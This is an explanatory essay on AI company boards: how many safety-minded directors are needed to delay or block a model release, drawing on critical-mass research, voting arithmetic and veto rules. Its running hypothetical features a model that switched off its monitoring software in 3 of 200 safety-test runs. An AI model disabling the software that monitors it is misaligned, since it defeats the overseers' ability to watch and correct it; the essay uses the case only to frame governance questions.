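# How many safety-minded directors an AI company's board needs before oversight changes decisions

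## What a board decides, and how to tell whether oversight changed a decision

A board of directors holds final legal authority over how a company runs. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who manages the business day to day, and it approves or rejects the company's largest decisions. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic point to their boards as a check on executives who might build or release something dangerous. That check depends partly on who the directors are, so people who study these companies ask how many directors must take the danger seriously before the company acts differently.

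### What the board does

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. A proposal passes if a majority of the directors at a meeting vote for it, and a majority of all directors must be present (a quorum). A company's founding documents can require a larger majority, lower the quorum to a third of the board, or give some directors more votes than others. Outside a meeting, the board can act only if every director consents, so one director who objects can force a discussion but cannot defeat the proposal alone. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove them.

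Boards also delegate work to committees. Delaware allows a committee of one director, and the board can give it almost all of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or decide a few matters that need shareholders' approval. A few people can therefore hold a power that the full board seldom uses. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of four at OpenAI could halt the release of a new AI system.

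The OECD's non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015) lists what boards should do: guide strategy, review budgets and large acquisitions, oversee risk management, and select, monitor and if necessary replace the chief executive. The list does not include approving each new product, and in practice executives settle many matters before the board hears of them. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. When one of those companies had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and then updated the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

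Some AI companies leave the decision to release a model to executives. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling the most severe risks, gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, though the board may reverse it. OpenAI (2026) still called that policy the foundation of its approach a year later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. They found that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer received the test reports and then shared their decisions with the board. In most of the twelve policies, they could not tell who had the last word or a veto. Where executives decide by default, a release they approve goes ahead unless the board acts, so directors who object must persuade their colleagues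 to intervene, not just withhold their own approval.

### Which directors count as safety-minded

Suppose an AI company has seven directors, and its chief executive wants to release a new model on 1 March. In 3 of 200 runs of one safety test, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it, and the engineers cannot explain why. The chief executive suspects a fault in the test. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so the company would lose customers every month it waited.

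Two of the seven, the chief executive and a co-founder who runs research, are executive directors, who work for the company they help to oversee. The other five are independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company. National rules differ on the details, but the OECD gives typical tests, such as having no close family or business link to management and taking no pay from the company beyond a director's fee. These tests are meant to find people who can judge the chief executive more freely because their living does not depend on the chief executive. But a director can pass all these tests and still think that fears about AI are overblown. An independent director who made a career in retail might be the keenest of the seven to beat the competitor, while the co-founder, an executive, might want to wait.

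A safety-minded director is one who would accept a real commercial cost to reduce a serious risk from the company's AI, whoever appointed them. In this case, they would be willing to lose a month's customers to find out what happened in those three runs. They might still vote for the 1 March release if, after hearing from the engineers, they decided that the test was faulty. Being safety-minded doesn't make a director a delegate for a cause. The OECD principles say directors should serve the company and all its shareholders, whoever nominated them, and warn against boards that behave as an assembly of representatives from different constituencies.

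Whether a director meets the definition of safety-minded depends on what they would do when caution costs money, which outsiders have to guess from imperfect signs. Occasionally the signs agree, as they do for Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and later founded a research organisation on the subject. The Foundation praised him for taking the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Almost anyone would consider him a safety-minded director, but on the board of the company itself he is an observer and has no vote.

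Other directors are much harder to classify as safety-minded or not. Vas Narasimhan reached Anthropic's board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, which is some evidence that he is concerned about risk. But his expertise is in medicines, and Anthropic cited his part in developing and winning approval for more than 35 of them. Years of dealing with drug regulators might equally make a director patient with safety testing or comfortable selling a product with known side effects. Public statements are weak evidence too, because they are easy to make. When Chris Liddell joined the same board, Anthropic quoted him as saying that the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies do, but a director could sincerely believe that and still vote for every release.

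A record of how each director voted when safety and revenue conflicted would be better evidence, but companies do not publish one. Counting only the directors who have publicly fought a release would make it true by definition that safety-minded directors matter. The count is therefore usually a range. If one of the seven directors in the example used to be an alignment researcher, another was appointed by an outside trust and a third gives speeches about AI risk, the board has between zero and three safety-minded directors on those signs alone, and possibly a fourth in the co-founder.

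Researchers who study ordinary companies face the same difficulty. They would most like to compare how boards behave, but they can rarely observe that, so they compare structure, such as the proportion of directors from outside management, and presume that behaviour follows from it (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*).

### From a question to a dismissal

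Oversight can change a decision a little or a lot. The mildest step is to ask for information. Directors tell the engineers to report on the three runs before the end of February, and the release date stands unless their report alarms someone. But the chair of OpenAI's safety committee said in court that its requests for more data had sometimes ended up delaying a model, according to testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

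Directors can also attach a condition. They might let the model go out on 1 March, but without the feature that lets it run programs unattended, or only to a few hundred customers until the engineers have an explanation. Some conditions change much more than others. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in coding their minutes, separated "minor initiatives", such as approving a lease with some details revised, from "major" ones, in which the board worked out a new policy of its own. Limiting a launch to customers who had already signed up would be minor, while removing the feature that most of them wanted to pay for would be major.

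A delay hurts the company more. If the board moves the release to 1 April so that the engineers can rerun the test, the company's competitor gains a month. If the board blocks the release, there is no new date, and the company must retrain the model or abandon it. A delay and a block can be hard to tell apart at the time, because a delay "until we understand the result" becomes a block if nobody works out what the result means.

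Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest step a board can take against management, but it does not necessarily do the most for safety, because a successor could release the same model on 2 March. The scale therefore measures how far directors are willing to go against the executives, and the effect on risk has to be assessed separately.

A board overrules executives when it acts against their wishes by rejecting, delaying or changing what they propose. Asking a question does not count, and attaching a condition counts only if the executives resisted it.

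The bottom and top of this scale are linked, because directors may have to risk losing the chief executive even to win a small change. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. One board refused to approve it and demanded a new budget with deep cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget unchanged. Directors who want only a condition on the March release may get the same reply, and they may drop the condition if they are not prepared to lose the chief executive.

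### A number of directors and a share of the seats

Suppose three of a board's seven directors want to wait. They hold 43% of the seats and need one more vote for a majority. On a board of twelve, the same three would hold 25% and need four more.

| Directors on the board | Share held by three | Votes needed if all attend | Further votes the three need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 43% | 4 | 1 |
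| 9 | 33% | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 25% | 7 | 4 |

Absences widen the gap between the two boards. If two of the other four directors miss a meeting of the seven-member board, the three safety-minded directors are a majority of the five present. Three directors can never be a majority at a meeting of the twelve-member board under Delaware's ordinary quorum, because at least seven must attend.

Whether the number of safety-minded directors or their share of the board matters more depends on how directors influence one another. If the main difficulty is speaking up alone, two allies may help as much on a board of twelve as on a board of seven. But the share matters more when these directors need to win votes, and a company can reduce it without removing anyone by adding seats for other directors.

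### Whether the decision would have gone the same way

Oversight has changed a decision only if the decision would otherwise have gone differently. Suppose the board votes to postpone a model's release from March to 1 April, and newspapers report that directors stopped a risky launch. If the company's servers were not going to be ready before April, the chief executive would have had to postpone anyway, so the vote did not change the release date. Now suppose the board approves the March release in ten minutes, but a week earlier the chief executive had removed the model's access to its monitoring software because he expected three directors to object. The minutes would record only a quick approval, although the directors' expected objections had changed what the company released.

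Outsiders seldom learn enough to tell such cases apart. Four of the eleven companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year the minutes covered. Boards forced at least two of those departures, though both could have passed for voluntary. One chief executive stopped reporting worsening operating figures to the board. Directors let it be known that they wanted a change, and the chief executive found a good job elsewhere. The company's public announcement was a standard one, thanking the chief executive for a significant contribution. The researchers could tell that these departures were forced because they had full minutes and had interviewed directors, but even they could not observe dealings between directors and chief executives outside the boardroom. People who study AI companies usually have much less information.

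Comparing companies does not settle whether oversight changed a decision because, as Adams and colleagues stress, a board's makeup and its actions often have common causes. A founder who already worries about AI risk may choose directors who share the worry, and the company may then postpone releases that the founder would have postponed without them. The comparison would show more caution at companies with more safety-minded directors, even if the directors contributed none of it.

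The most convincing evidence that oversight changed a decision combines a record of what executives proposed before the board met, signs that they resisted the change, and proof of what the company did next. Few cases have all three. For instance, a director's public objection shows that there was a disagreement, but not whether it had any effect.

Some people think safety-minded directors in the minority gain influence sharply once they reach a critical mass of about three, or a third of the seats. Others think executives can ignore any minority, so nothing changes until safety-minded directors have a majority or a veto, the power to stop a decision without a vote of the full board. Still others think the number matters less than who appoints the directors, what information they get and whether anyone outside the company can put pressure on it.

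## The view that three directors, or about a third of the board, are enough

According to the critical mass view, one safety-minded director on a board of seven changes little and a second helps somewhat, but a third changes how the whole board behaves, even without a majority. The evidence comes almost entirely from research on women directors, whom researchers can count from annual reports, and it may not apply to directors who are in a minority because of their opinions.

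### Why a lone member of a group has little influence

Rosabeth Moss Kanter, an American sociologist, set out the theory in 1977 in *Men and Women of the Corporation*. *Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) recounts that her evidence came from a sales force of 300 people, 20 of whom were women. She called the women tokens because colleagues treated them as representatives of women in general rather than as individuals. Zimmer, in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, likens the token to the outsider described in older sociology, who meets every formal requirement for joining a group but lacks traits that its members expect, such as a particular race or sex. A director in this position may have much less influence than other directors with the same vote.

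Kanter described three pressures on tokens, each of which can weaken a director. One is visibility. Everyone notices what a token does, so a mistake hurts a token more than it would hurt anyone else, and some tokens avoid conflict as a result. A director who feels watched has a reason to let a doubtful proposal pass, because colleagues will remember an objection that turns out to be wrong.

The majority also exaggerate how much they differ from the token. The token's presence makes them more aware of what they have in common, and they may move their frank conversations elsewhere. Directors might talk at a dinner the night before a board meeting, for example, and make up their minds before the token hears the arguments.

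The last pressure is to play a stereotyped role. Men in the company Kanter studied cast some of the women in roles such as mother or pet, and a woman could find it easier to play the part than to fight it. A role makes a director's remarks predictable, and people tend to give less weight to an objection they expected. On the seven-member board, a lone director who asked about the three failed runs might become known as the person who always brings up safety.

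All three pressures should ease as the minority grows. Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2012), in *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance*, summarise how Kanter sorted groups by their share of women. A uniform group has none, a skewed group has up to 20%, a tilted group has 20 to 40% and a balanced group has 40 to 60%. Women in a skewed group are tokens. In a tilted group there are enough women to form alliances, and their colleagues start to see them as individuals because they visibly differ from one another.

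Joecks and colleagues consider these boundaries rather arbitrary, and other researchers who cite Kanter draw them elsewhere. Tilbury and Sealy (2024), in *Seen and not heard*, describe minorities of less than 15% as tokens, while Schwartz-Ziv (2017), in *Gender and Board Activeness*, takes Kanter to mean that women need at least 35% of a group to stop being tokens. On a board of twelve, a minority would need two seats to reach 15% and five to reach 35%.

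### What directors say about the third woman

Kramer, Konrad and Erkut (2006), in *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards*, argued that the critical mass of women on a board is three. They interviewed 50 women directors, 12 chief executives and 7 corporate secretaries (who organise board meetings and keep the records) at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. Few boards had three women at the time. Among the top 500 companies in 2005, 53 had no women directors, 182 had one, 189 had two and 76 had three or more.

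Women who had served alone told the interviewers that colleagues ignored what they said, left them out of social events and even some discussions where decisions took shape, and treated their opinions as "the woman's point of view". When a board had two women, each could make sure the other was heard, even if she disagreed, by returning to the topic the other had raised and pressing the board to deal with it properly. But directors were still conscious of gender, which made the two women wary of working together too openly. When there were three, the women often disagreed with one another in front of the board, so nobody could treat any one of them as speaking for all women. Interviewees said that boards then found it harder to dismiss difficult issues.

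This is a plausible account of why the third person matters more than the second, and it comes from people who were present. But a board that recruits a third woman may also have gained a new chair who welcomes questions, and an interviewee could easily credit the woman with a change the chair made. In addition, most of the interviewees were women directors describing their own contribution.

Broome, Conley and Krawiec's *Does Critical Mass Matter?* (2011), a similar study, was less favorable to the theory. It drew on 46 interviews with directors and other insiders about race and gender on boards. Some women said that having other women on the board made them more comfortable. Yet interviewees also seemed to relish having been the first or only woman, which is hard to square with the idea that it had held them back. Except perhaps in employee relations, Broome and colleagues found little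 support for the claim that a critical mass of women leads a board to different outcomes. Interviewees in both studies said that greater numbers ease the strain on a minority, which supports part of the theory. They differed over whether the board then makes different decisions, and that matters more for a board that oversees dangerous technology.

In addition to interviews, Tilbury and Sealy observed the meetings of three boards that each had at least three women. They found that women still struggled to contribute across the whole agenda, particularly during critical debates, and supported one another in order to be heard. Kramer and colleagues had described similar support as a benefit of having allies, but Tilbury and Sealy counted it as "process loss", meaning difficulties in how people interact that keep a group from doing as well as it could. Three directors who must use part of a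 debate to get their colleagues to listen have less time left to make their argument.

Tilbury and Sealy had no boards with one or two women for comparison, so a third woman may well have improved matters on the boards they watched. Their explanation still challenges the theory. They suggest that gender can act as a difference in status, and that it interacts with other job-related characteristics. If colleagues discount a director because they consider her junior, two more directors they consider equally junior may not help her much.

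### Three women and company performance

Joecks and colleagues tested whether companies with more women directors do better financially, using data on 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005. German companies have two boards, and the researchers looked at the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers who run the business. They measured financial performance by return on equity, a company's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital.

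| Type of board | Women's share | Average return on equity | Yearly observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 9.6% | 394 |
| Skewed | Under 20% | 7.7% | 360 |
| Tilted | 20% to under 40% | 12.3% | 79 |
| Balanced | 40% or more | 12.4% | 5 |

The pattern fits Kanter's theory, since companies did worst when women were present only as tokens. To locate the turning point without assuming it in advance, Joecks and colleagues then fitted a curve. They used an index of diversity, H, which is 0 for an all-male board and 1 for a board that is half women. If women hold a share p of the seats, H = 4p(1 − p). With other factors held constant, they estimated that a company's return on equity differed from that of a company with an all-male board by

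−18.2H + 21.1H² percentage points.

This expression is lowest when H is about 0.43, which corresponds to a board with about 12% women and a return nearly four points below that of an all-male board. It rises back to zero when H is about 0.86, or 31% women. Joecks and colleagues round these percentages to 10% and 30%. The boards they studied averaged between eleven and twelve members, so they equate 30% with about three women.

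Returns do not jump at 30%, the share that Joecks and colleagues call a critical mass. They rise with each woman added after the low point, and 30% is where mixed boards catch up with all-male ones. On a board of eleven, the formula puts returns 3.4 points below the all-male level with two women, 1.1 points below with three and 1.3 points above with four. The location of the turning point is also uncertain, because only a tenth of the observations came from boards with at least 20% women. Joecks and colleagues call the 30% figure tentative because it did not hold up when they changed the measure of performance or the factors they controlled for.

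In a simpler comparison, companies with three or more women directors had returns about five points higher than companies with one, and the advantage persisted with other measures of performance. Joecks and colleagues also cite a survey by Torchia and colleagues (2011) of 317 Norwegian companies in 2005 and 2006, in which companies with three or more women directors reported more innovation. But Norway had passed a law in 2003 that required public limited companies to give women at least 40% of board seats by 2008. Some companies may have had three women because they complied early, and companies that act early may be more innovative anyway.

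Other studies of performance have had conflicting results. Joecks and colleagues list 18 earlier studies, including the Norwegian survey. Eight found some kind of positive link between women directors and how well a company or organisation did, five found a negative link, three found none and two had mixed results. A U-shaped relationship could explain the disagreement. Researchers who looked at boards with very few women would see only the falling part of the curve, and those who looked at boards with many would see the rising part. A straight line fitted to both parts would be flat.

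That explanation does not work for the Norwegian quota, which took boards well past 30%. Schwartz-Ziv cites two studies of its short-term effects, which found that profits and share values fell. Supporters of critical mass can point out that the quota also led companies to appoint younger and less experienced directors, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of numbers. But they would then have to accept that reaching the threshold is not enough if the new directors lack the experience that colleagues respect.

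All these comparisons between companies may also reflect a common cause, since a well-run company might both earn more and appoint more women. Joecks and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing each year's returns with the previous year's board. This makes it less likely that good results led companies to appoint women, but it does not rule out a lasting difference between companies. More than a third of the companies never changed the proportion of women on their boards during the study, so the researchers had to rely partly on comparing one company with another.

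### Comparing meetings of the same board

Schwartz-Ziv avoided much of this problem by using the minutes of the eleven Israeli companies to compare meetings of the same board. Directors sometimes missed meetings or left the board during the year, so a board might meet with two women one month and three the next. For each of 1,313 issues that came before the full boards, she recorded whether the board took action, meaning that it asked for more information or took an initiative, such as proposing its own step.

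| Women present | Issues discussed | Share on which the board acted |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 324 | 9.6% |
| Two | 219 | 11.0% |
| Three | 265 | 17.0% |
| Four or more | 505 | 13.1% |

A second woman made little difference and a third made a large one, as the theory of critical mass predicts, but the theory doesn't explain the fall when a fourth arrived. After adjusting for the company, the topic, the number of directors present and their experience, Schwartz-Ziv found that boards with at least three women and three men in the room were 9.8 percentage points more likely to act on an issue. That is an increase of 79% relative to the average across all meetings, in which boards acted on 12.4% of issues. She found no such effect with a threshold of two of each.

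She could also see which directors acted. On average, each woman present took action alone on 0.8% of issues. When at least three women attended, that rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, nearly tripling, while the change among men was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the best support in the literature for Kanter's mechanism, because the minority members themselves became more active when more of them were present.

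More women might attend when they expect a difficult meeting, so Schwartz-Ziv also ran an analysis that used only the variation in attendance caused by scheduling. The companies paid directors $200 to $300 for each meeting they attended, which gave a director more reason to travel to a board meeting if one of her committees met on the same day. Companies set those dates six to twelve months ahead, before anyone knew the agenda. Boards with three women were still more active in this analysis.

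The objection that companies with three women directors differ from others is weaker for the Israeli companies, because since 1993 the law has required companies in which the state holds at least half the shares to give women appropriate representation on their boards. These companies therefore had less choice about appointing women than the German ones did. Even so, eleven companies whose directors are appointed by government ministers are limited evidence for a general rule. The woman whose arrival brought the number to three may also have been someone who asks a lot of questions, and the study didn't adjust for temperament, only for directors' education and executive experience.

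The minutes also bear on whether the threshold is a number or a share of directors. The two are hard to separate because about eight directors attended the average meeting, so three women made up 37% of those present. To try to separate them, Schwartz-Ziv grouped meetings by the proportion of women. Boards were more active when women made up 35 to 65% of those present, but she detected no increase in activity when one sex made up only 25 to 35%. If the threshold is a share, three directors on a board of twelve, with 25% of the seats, would not be enough.

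In committees, which averaged about four directors, Schwartz-Ziv found no threshold at either one or two members of each sex. Women were more active than men in these committees, and she suggests they may feel more comfortable in small teams. An AI company that gives safety decisions to a committee of four might therefore need fewer safety-minded directors there than on its full board for them to speak freely.

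Men in a small minority often escape the effects that women in a small minority suffer, which would not happen if only proportions mattered. King, Hebl and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Tokenism*, treat this as a reason to look beyond numbers to the climate in which women work. Schwartz-Ziv's figures offer some support for the view that numbers matter for men too. Boards acted on only about 4% of issues when two men or fewer were in the room, compared with about 13% when there were more. However, only 115 issues came up at meetings with so few men, and the effect of having three men was no longer clear after her adjustments.

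### Why influence might jump

Kanter's theory explains why a minority should gain influence as it grows, but not why the gain should come suddenly. Hewstone and colleagues tested the theory on women and men in universities and found that a group's perceived impact and status rose steadily with its share. The best evidence for a sudden change comes from a game unrelated to boards or gender.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups. In each round, random pairs within a group looked at a picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only what they and their partner had typed. Every group soon settled on a single name, and the researchers then sent in confederates who always typed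 the same alternative name.

In five of the groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and the old name stayed in use. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the remaining five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one of the five pairs of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

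A modest increase in the size of the minority can set off a cascade because of how players decided when to switch. They behaved roughly as if they remembered the last dozen rounds and picked the name most likely to match their next partner's. Suppose a player switches after meeting the new name in at least seven of the last twelve rounds. The chance of this at any given moment is about 1 in 1,500 if 15% of partners use the new name, and about 1 in 70 if 25% do. Each switch makes the new name more common, which makes the next player more likely to switch.

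A vote on releasing an AI model differs from this game in several ways. The players had no stake in which name won and wanted only to match their partners, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had. A director who favours the 1 March release believes that waiting would lose the company customers, and that belief does not weaken just because three colleagues disagree. Players did not know that anyone was trying to change the name, whereas directors know who is objecting and may suspect their motives. The game also ran for many rounds among people of equal standing, while a board may consider a release only once, at a meeting where the chief executive knows far more about the product than anyone else.

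The experiment is a better guide to a board's habits than to its votes. Expecting to see safety test results before a launch is a convention, and it can spread much as the names did in the experiment. If two or three directors ask for the results every time, executives may start to bring them unprompted, and other directors may come to see a proposal without them as incomplete. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their calculations, a bias towards the established convention raised the threshold slightly, and they note that people's emotional commitment to old ways can add resistance that the game did not include.

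### From a more active board to a different decision

Three directors on a board of seven still lose a vote four to three, so a critical mass can change the decision only by changing someone's mind. The theory's supporters have a reasonable account of how that happens. If three directors press for an explanation of the failed runs, the engineers have to produce one, and a fourth director who had assumed the test was faulty may learn that it was not. Executives who expect such questions may also fix the problem before the meeting.

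Most of the studies did not measure anything so specific. Return on equity could rise because directors restrained a reckless chief executive or because they encouraged a bolder one, and a safety-minded director may want the company to earn less for a while. Schwartz-Ziv's measure is closer to what happens in a boardroom, but it combines requests for an update, which don't overrule anyone, with initiatives, some of them minor. Initiatives alone became about nine percentage points more common with three women present, but the figure does not show how many of them the chief executive opposed.

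Replacing a chief executive is the closest these studies come to a contested decision. Schwartz-Ziv examined all 34 Israeli companies of this type from 2000 to 2009, when they changed chief executive 59 times. Having three women on the board did not by itself make a change more likely. But when a company was performing badly, its chief executive was more likely to leave if the board had at least three women and three men, and each percentage point fall in return on equity raised the chance by about two points. The figures include chief executives who left by choice as well as those the board forced out. They also concern poor financial results, which give all the directors a reason to want a change, whereas a delay for safety may require the majority to give up revenue because of a risk they do not believe in.

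## The view that only a majority or a veto changes decisions

Three safety-minded directors on a board of seven can probably get questions answered and small conditions attached, because the other four lose little by agreeing. But delaying the 1 March release would lose customers to a competitor, and a chief executive who knows that the four will approve the release anyway has no need to offer the three anything. On this view, a minority has least influence over the decisions where it would matter most. The four need not be reckless; they may have listened carefully and concluded that the test was faulty.

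A laboratory experiment supports part of this argument. In *Board structures around the world*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello put students into boards of seven that had to accept or reject a project. Some played insiders, who knew whether the project was good or bad but earned more if the board accepted it either way. The others played "watchdogs", who didn't know and who gained from accepting only good projects. Everyone talked before voting, and insiders could lie.

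| Board | How often it made the right decision |
|---|---|
| Three watchdogs and four insiders | 61.7% |
| Three watchdogs with a separate veto, and four insiders | 80% |
| A majority of watchdogs | At least 93.3% |

The 61.7% figure overstates what the minority achieved, because everyone wanted to accept good projects. When the project was bad, boards with three watchdogs rejected it in only 5 of 28 rounds. Insiders voted unanimously against a bad project in 3 of those 28 rounds, compared with 28 of 33 when four watchdogs outnumbered three insiders.

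These results come from boards whose members changed every round. When the same seven people stayed together, as real directors do, boards with three watchdogs did much better, though still not as well as boards with a watchdog majority. The players were also students competing for a few dollars, and the insiders knew for certain which projects were bad, whereas a chief executive may not know whether a model is dangerous.

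### Who needs the votes

Directors can vote only on what comes before them, and the chair usually draws up the agenda with the chief executive. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2014) lists lack of time and the power of managers among the obstacles to discussion. If the March release is the last item at a long meeting, three directors may have ten minutes to change a colleague's mind.

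The wording of the motion matters even more, because it determines which side needs a majority. Suppose one of the four directors who favour the release is ill, and the board splits three to three. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so a tie defeats it. The tie delays the release if the motion is to approve it, but lets the release go ahead if executives may proceed unless the board votes to postpone. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion, so it also helps the side that benefits from the default.

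Companies can adopt a special rule for ties, as Anthropic has, or appoint someone to prevent them. Ewens and Malenko (2025) found in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* that founders typically control the boards of venture-backed startups at first. Independent directors usually join after the second round of financing and hold the tie-breaking vote. They are especially likely to be on the board when founders and investors have more to disagree about. A lone safety-minded director in that seat could decide whether to release a model if the founders and investors disagreed, but could not block the release if both wanted it.

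A supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, can give a minority a veto. If a motion needs k votes on a board of n directors, then n − k + 1 of them can block it. On a board of seven, it takes four directors to block a release that needs four votes, three if it needs five and two if it needs six. On a board of twelve, three directors could block a release only if it needed at least ten votes. But supermajorities hurt safety-minded directors when they propose something. If overruling the chief executive took five votes on a board of seven, four safety-minded directors could not do it.

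Quorum rules can also help a minority, but less reliably. A meeting of the seven-member board needs four directors, so three who stay away can block it only if a fourth is also absent. The three may do better by attending a meeting that few others attend, though this doesn't work for every purpose. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* points out that under California law, creating a committee takes a majority of all the seats, so three of the seven directors could not create one however few of the others came.

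A board's empty seats also count in calculating its quorum. Applied Energetics had three board seats but only one remaining director, Farley, who issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that he could not validly do either alone, because a quorum was two.

### How a few directors can hold a veto

A company can also give safety-minded directors the power to block a release without giving them more seats, for example by giving them extra votes. If two of the seven directors had three votes each, they would hold six of the eleven votes, enough to outvote the other five.

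A more common way is to delegate the decision to a committee, such as the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. Under the Delaware Code, committees ordinarily follow the same majority rules as the full board, so two votes are enough on a committee of four if one member is absent. The other directors can't outvote a committee that has the power to stop a release.

Delaware law encourages companies to let directors with no stake in a deal veto it when the other party is a controlling shareholder, who might sway the board. Such a deal is usually much harder to challenge in court if a committee of at least two of these directors had the power to reject it but approved it. An AI company could treat a release similarly, on the grounds that executives and investors gain from it while other people bear much of the risk.

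Malenko's work suggests another reason to concentrate power. In her mathematical model of a board, directors don't always share what they know, because explaining it takes effort. She finds that giving one director the whole decision can be best even if all of them have the same aims and abilities. The others then have to explain what they know to have any influence, and the director in charge can use all of it. If directors differ, she would give the power to those who care least about agreeing with their colleagues.

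However, a veto can make a company too cautious. In the experiment by Gillette and colleagues, three watchdogs with a veto stopped more bad projects than three without one, but they also rejected more good ones. The watchdogs with a veto also had less contact with insiders, hearing from a single representative after the insiders had voted. Safety-minded directors may accept some needless delays, but each delay gives their colleagues a reason to remove the veto. If the board created the veto by an ordinary resolution, a majority can usually repeal it the same way. A veto in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, is harder to remove because shareholders normally have to agree.

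### A seven-seat example

Without a veto, a minority of safety-minded directors needs votes from other directors. How many they are likely to get depends heavily on whether the other directors decide independently. Suppose a precaution needs four votes on a board of seven, all seven attend, and every safety-minded director votes for it. Each of the others votes for it with probability 0.2. These numbers are hypothetical.

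| Safety-minded directors | Other votes needed | Chance of passing if the others decide independently | Chance of passing if the others vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 3% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 59% | 20% |
| 4 | None | 100% | 100% |

With three safety-minded directors, the precaution fails only if all four of the others vote against it. Each does so with probability 0.8, so if they decide independently, the chance of failure is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the precaution passes 59% of the time. With two, it fails if none of the other five votes for it (0.8⁵, or 33%) or if just one does (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%), which leaves 26%. In general, with s safety-minded directors, the chance of passing is the sum of

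C(7 − s, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ˢ⁻ᵏ

over every k from 4 − s to 7 − s, where k is the number of other directors who vote for the precaution and C(7 − s, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

If the other directors vote as a bloc with a 20% chance of supporting the precaution, its chance of passing stays at 20% with up to three safety-minded directors and rises to 100% with a fourth. So a threshold below a majority can exist only if some of the other directors vote independently. Even then, three is not a threshold, since the second safety-minded director adds 16 percentage points, the third adds 33 and the fourth adds 41.

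Real boards probably fall between the two columns. If the other four directors voted as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise, three safety-minded directors would get the precaution adopted about 40% of the time. Directors may vote together because they all rely on the chief executive's briefing, or because none wants to dissent alone. Malenko cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, partly because they feared looking incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers.

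### When a minority can change other directors' votes

The main reply to the view that only votes count is that directors can persuade each other, which the calculation leaves out. If three safety-minded directors could raise the chance that each of the others agrees from 20% to 40%, the precaution would pass 87% of the time when the others vote independently and 40% of the time when they vote as a bloc. They could do that only if their colleagues believed them.

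In Malenko's model, directors first decide whether to make the effort to explain what they know, and then they vote. Suppose one director has learned from an engineer that the three failed runs were real. In a secret ballot, this director could say nothing and vote against the release. In an open ballot, voting alone against the chief executive could harm the director, so the director has a reason to call colleagues beforehand and win some of them over. Pressure to conform can therefore improve a board's decisions, if it is not too strong and directors can talk without too much trouble. Malenko also finds that directors with less influence over the outcome have more reason to share what they know, because their information affects the decision only if others act on it.

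Being known for strong views can also help. If colleagues expect a director to raise any evidence of danger, they will take silence as a sign that there is none. In the model, this gives the director an extra reason to speak when there is evidence to report.

If directors find it too difficult to talk to each other, they may all vote for a release that each privately doubts, because each assumes the others support it. They would look like a bloc from outside, but a single well-supported objection might split them.

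Malenko's conclusions depend on a director being able to make colleagues fully understand the evidence. Harris and Raviv studied the harder case in which listeners can't check what they hear, in *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2008). Suppose the directors must decide how many customers will get the new model. The best number for the company is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000, and only the executives know it. The board knows that the executives always want 10,000 more than that. If directors believed whatever figure the executives gave them, the executives would inflate it.

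In the model, executives can credibly report only a range. With these numbers, they can tell the board whether the best number is below or above 30,000, and the board then chooses the middle of that range, 15,000 or 65,000. Executives who know the best number is exactly 30,000 would like 40,000, which is equally far from 15,000 and 65,000, so they gain nothing by lying. If they wanted at least 25,000 extra customers, nothing they said would be credible.

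This is a problem for the view that a majority is enough. Harris and Raviv assume that the harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size. If the executives choose, they launch to 10,000 customers too many, which is a harm of 10², or 100, with customers counted in thousands. If the directors choose after hearing the vague report, the average harm is about 308. A majority of outside directors with no information of their own would therefore do better to leave the decision to the executives, and the launch would still be 10,000 customers too large. They should decide themselves only if the executives wanted at least 29,000 customers too many.

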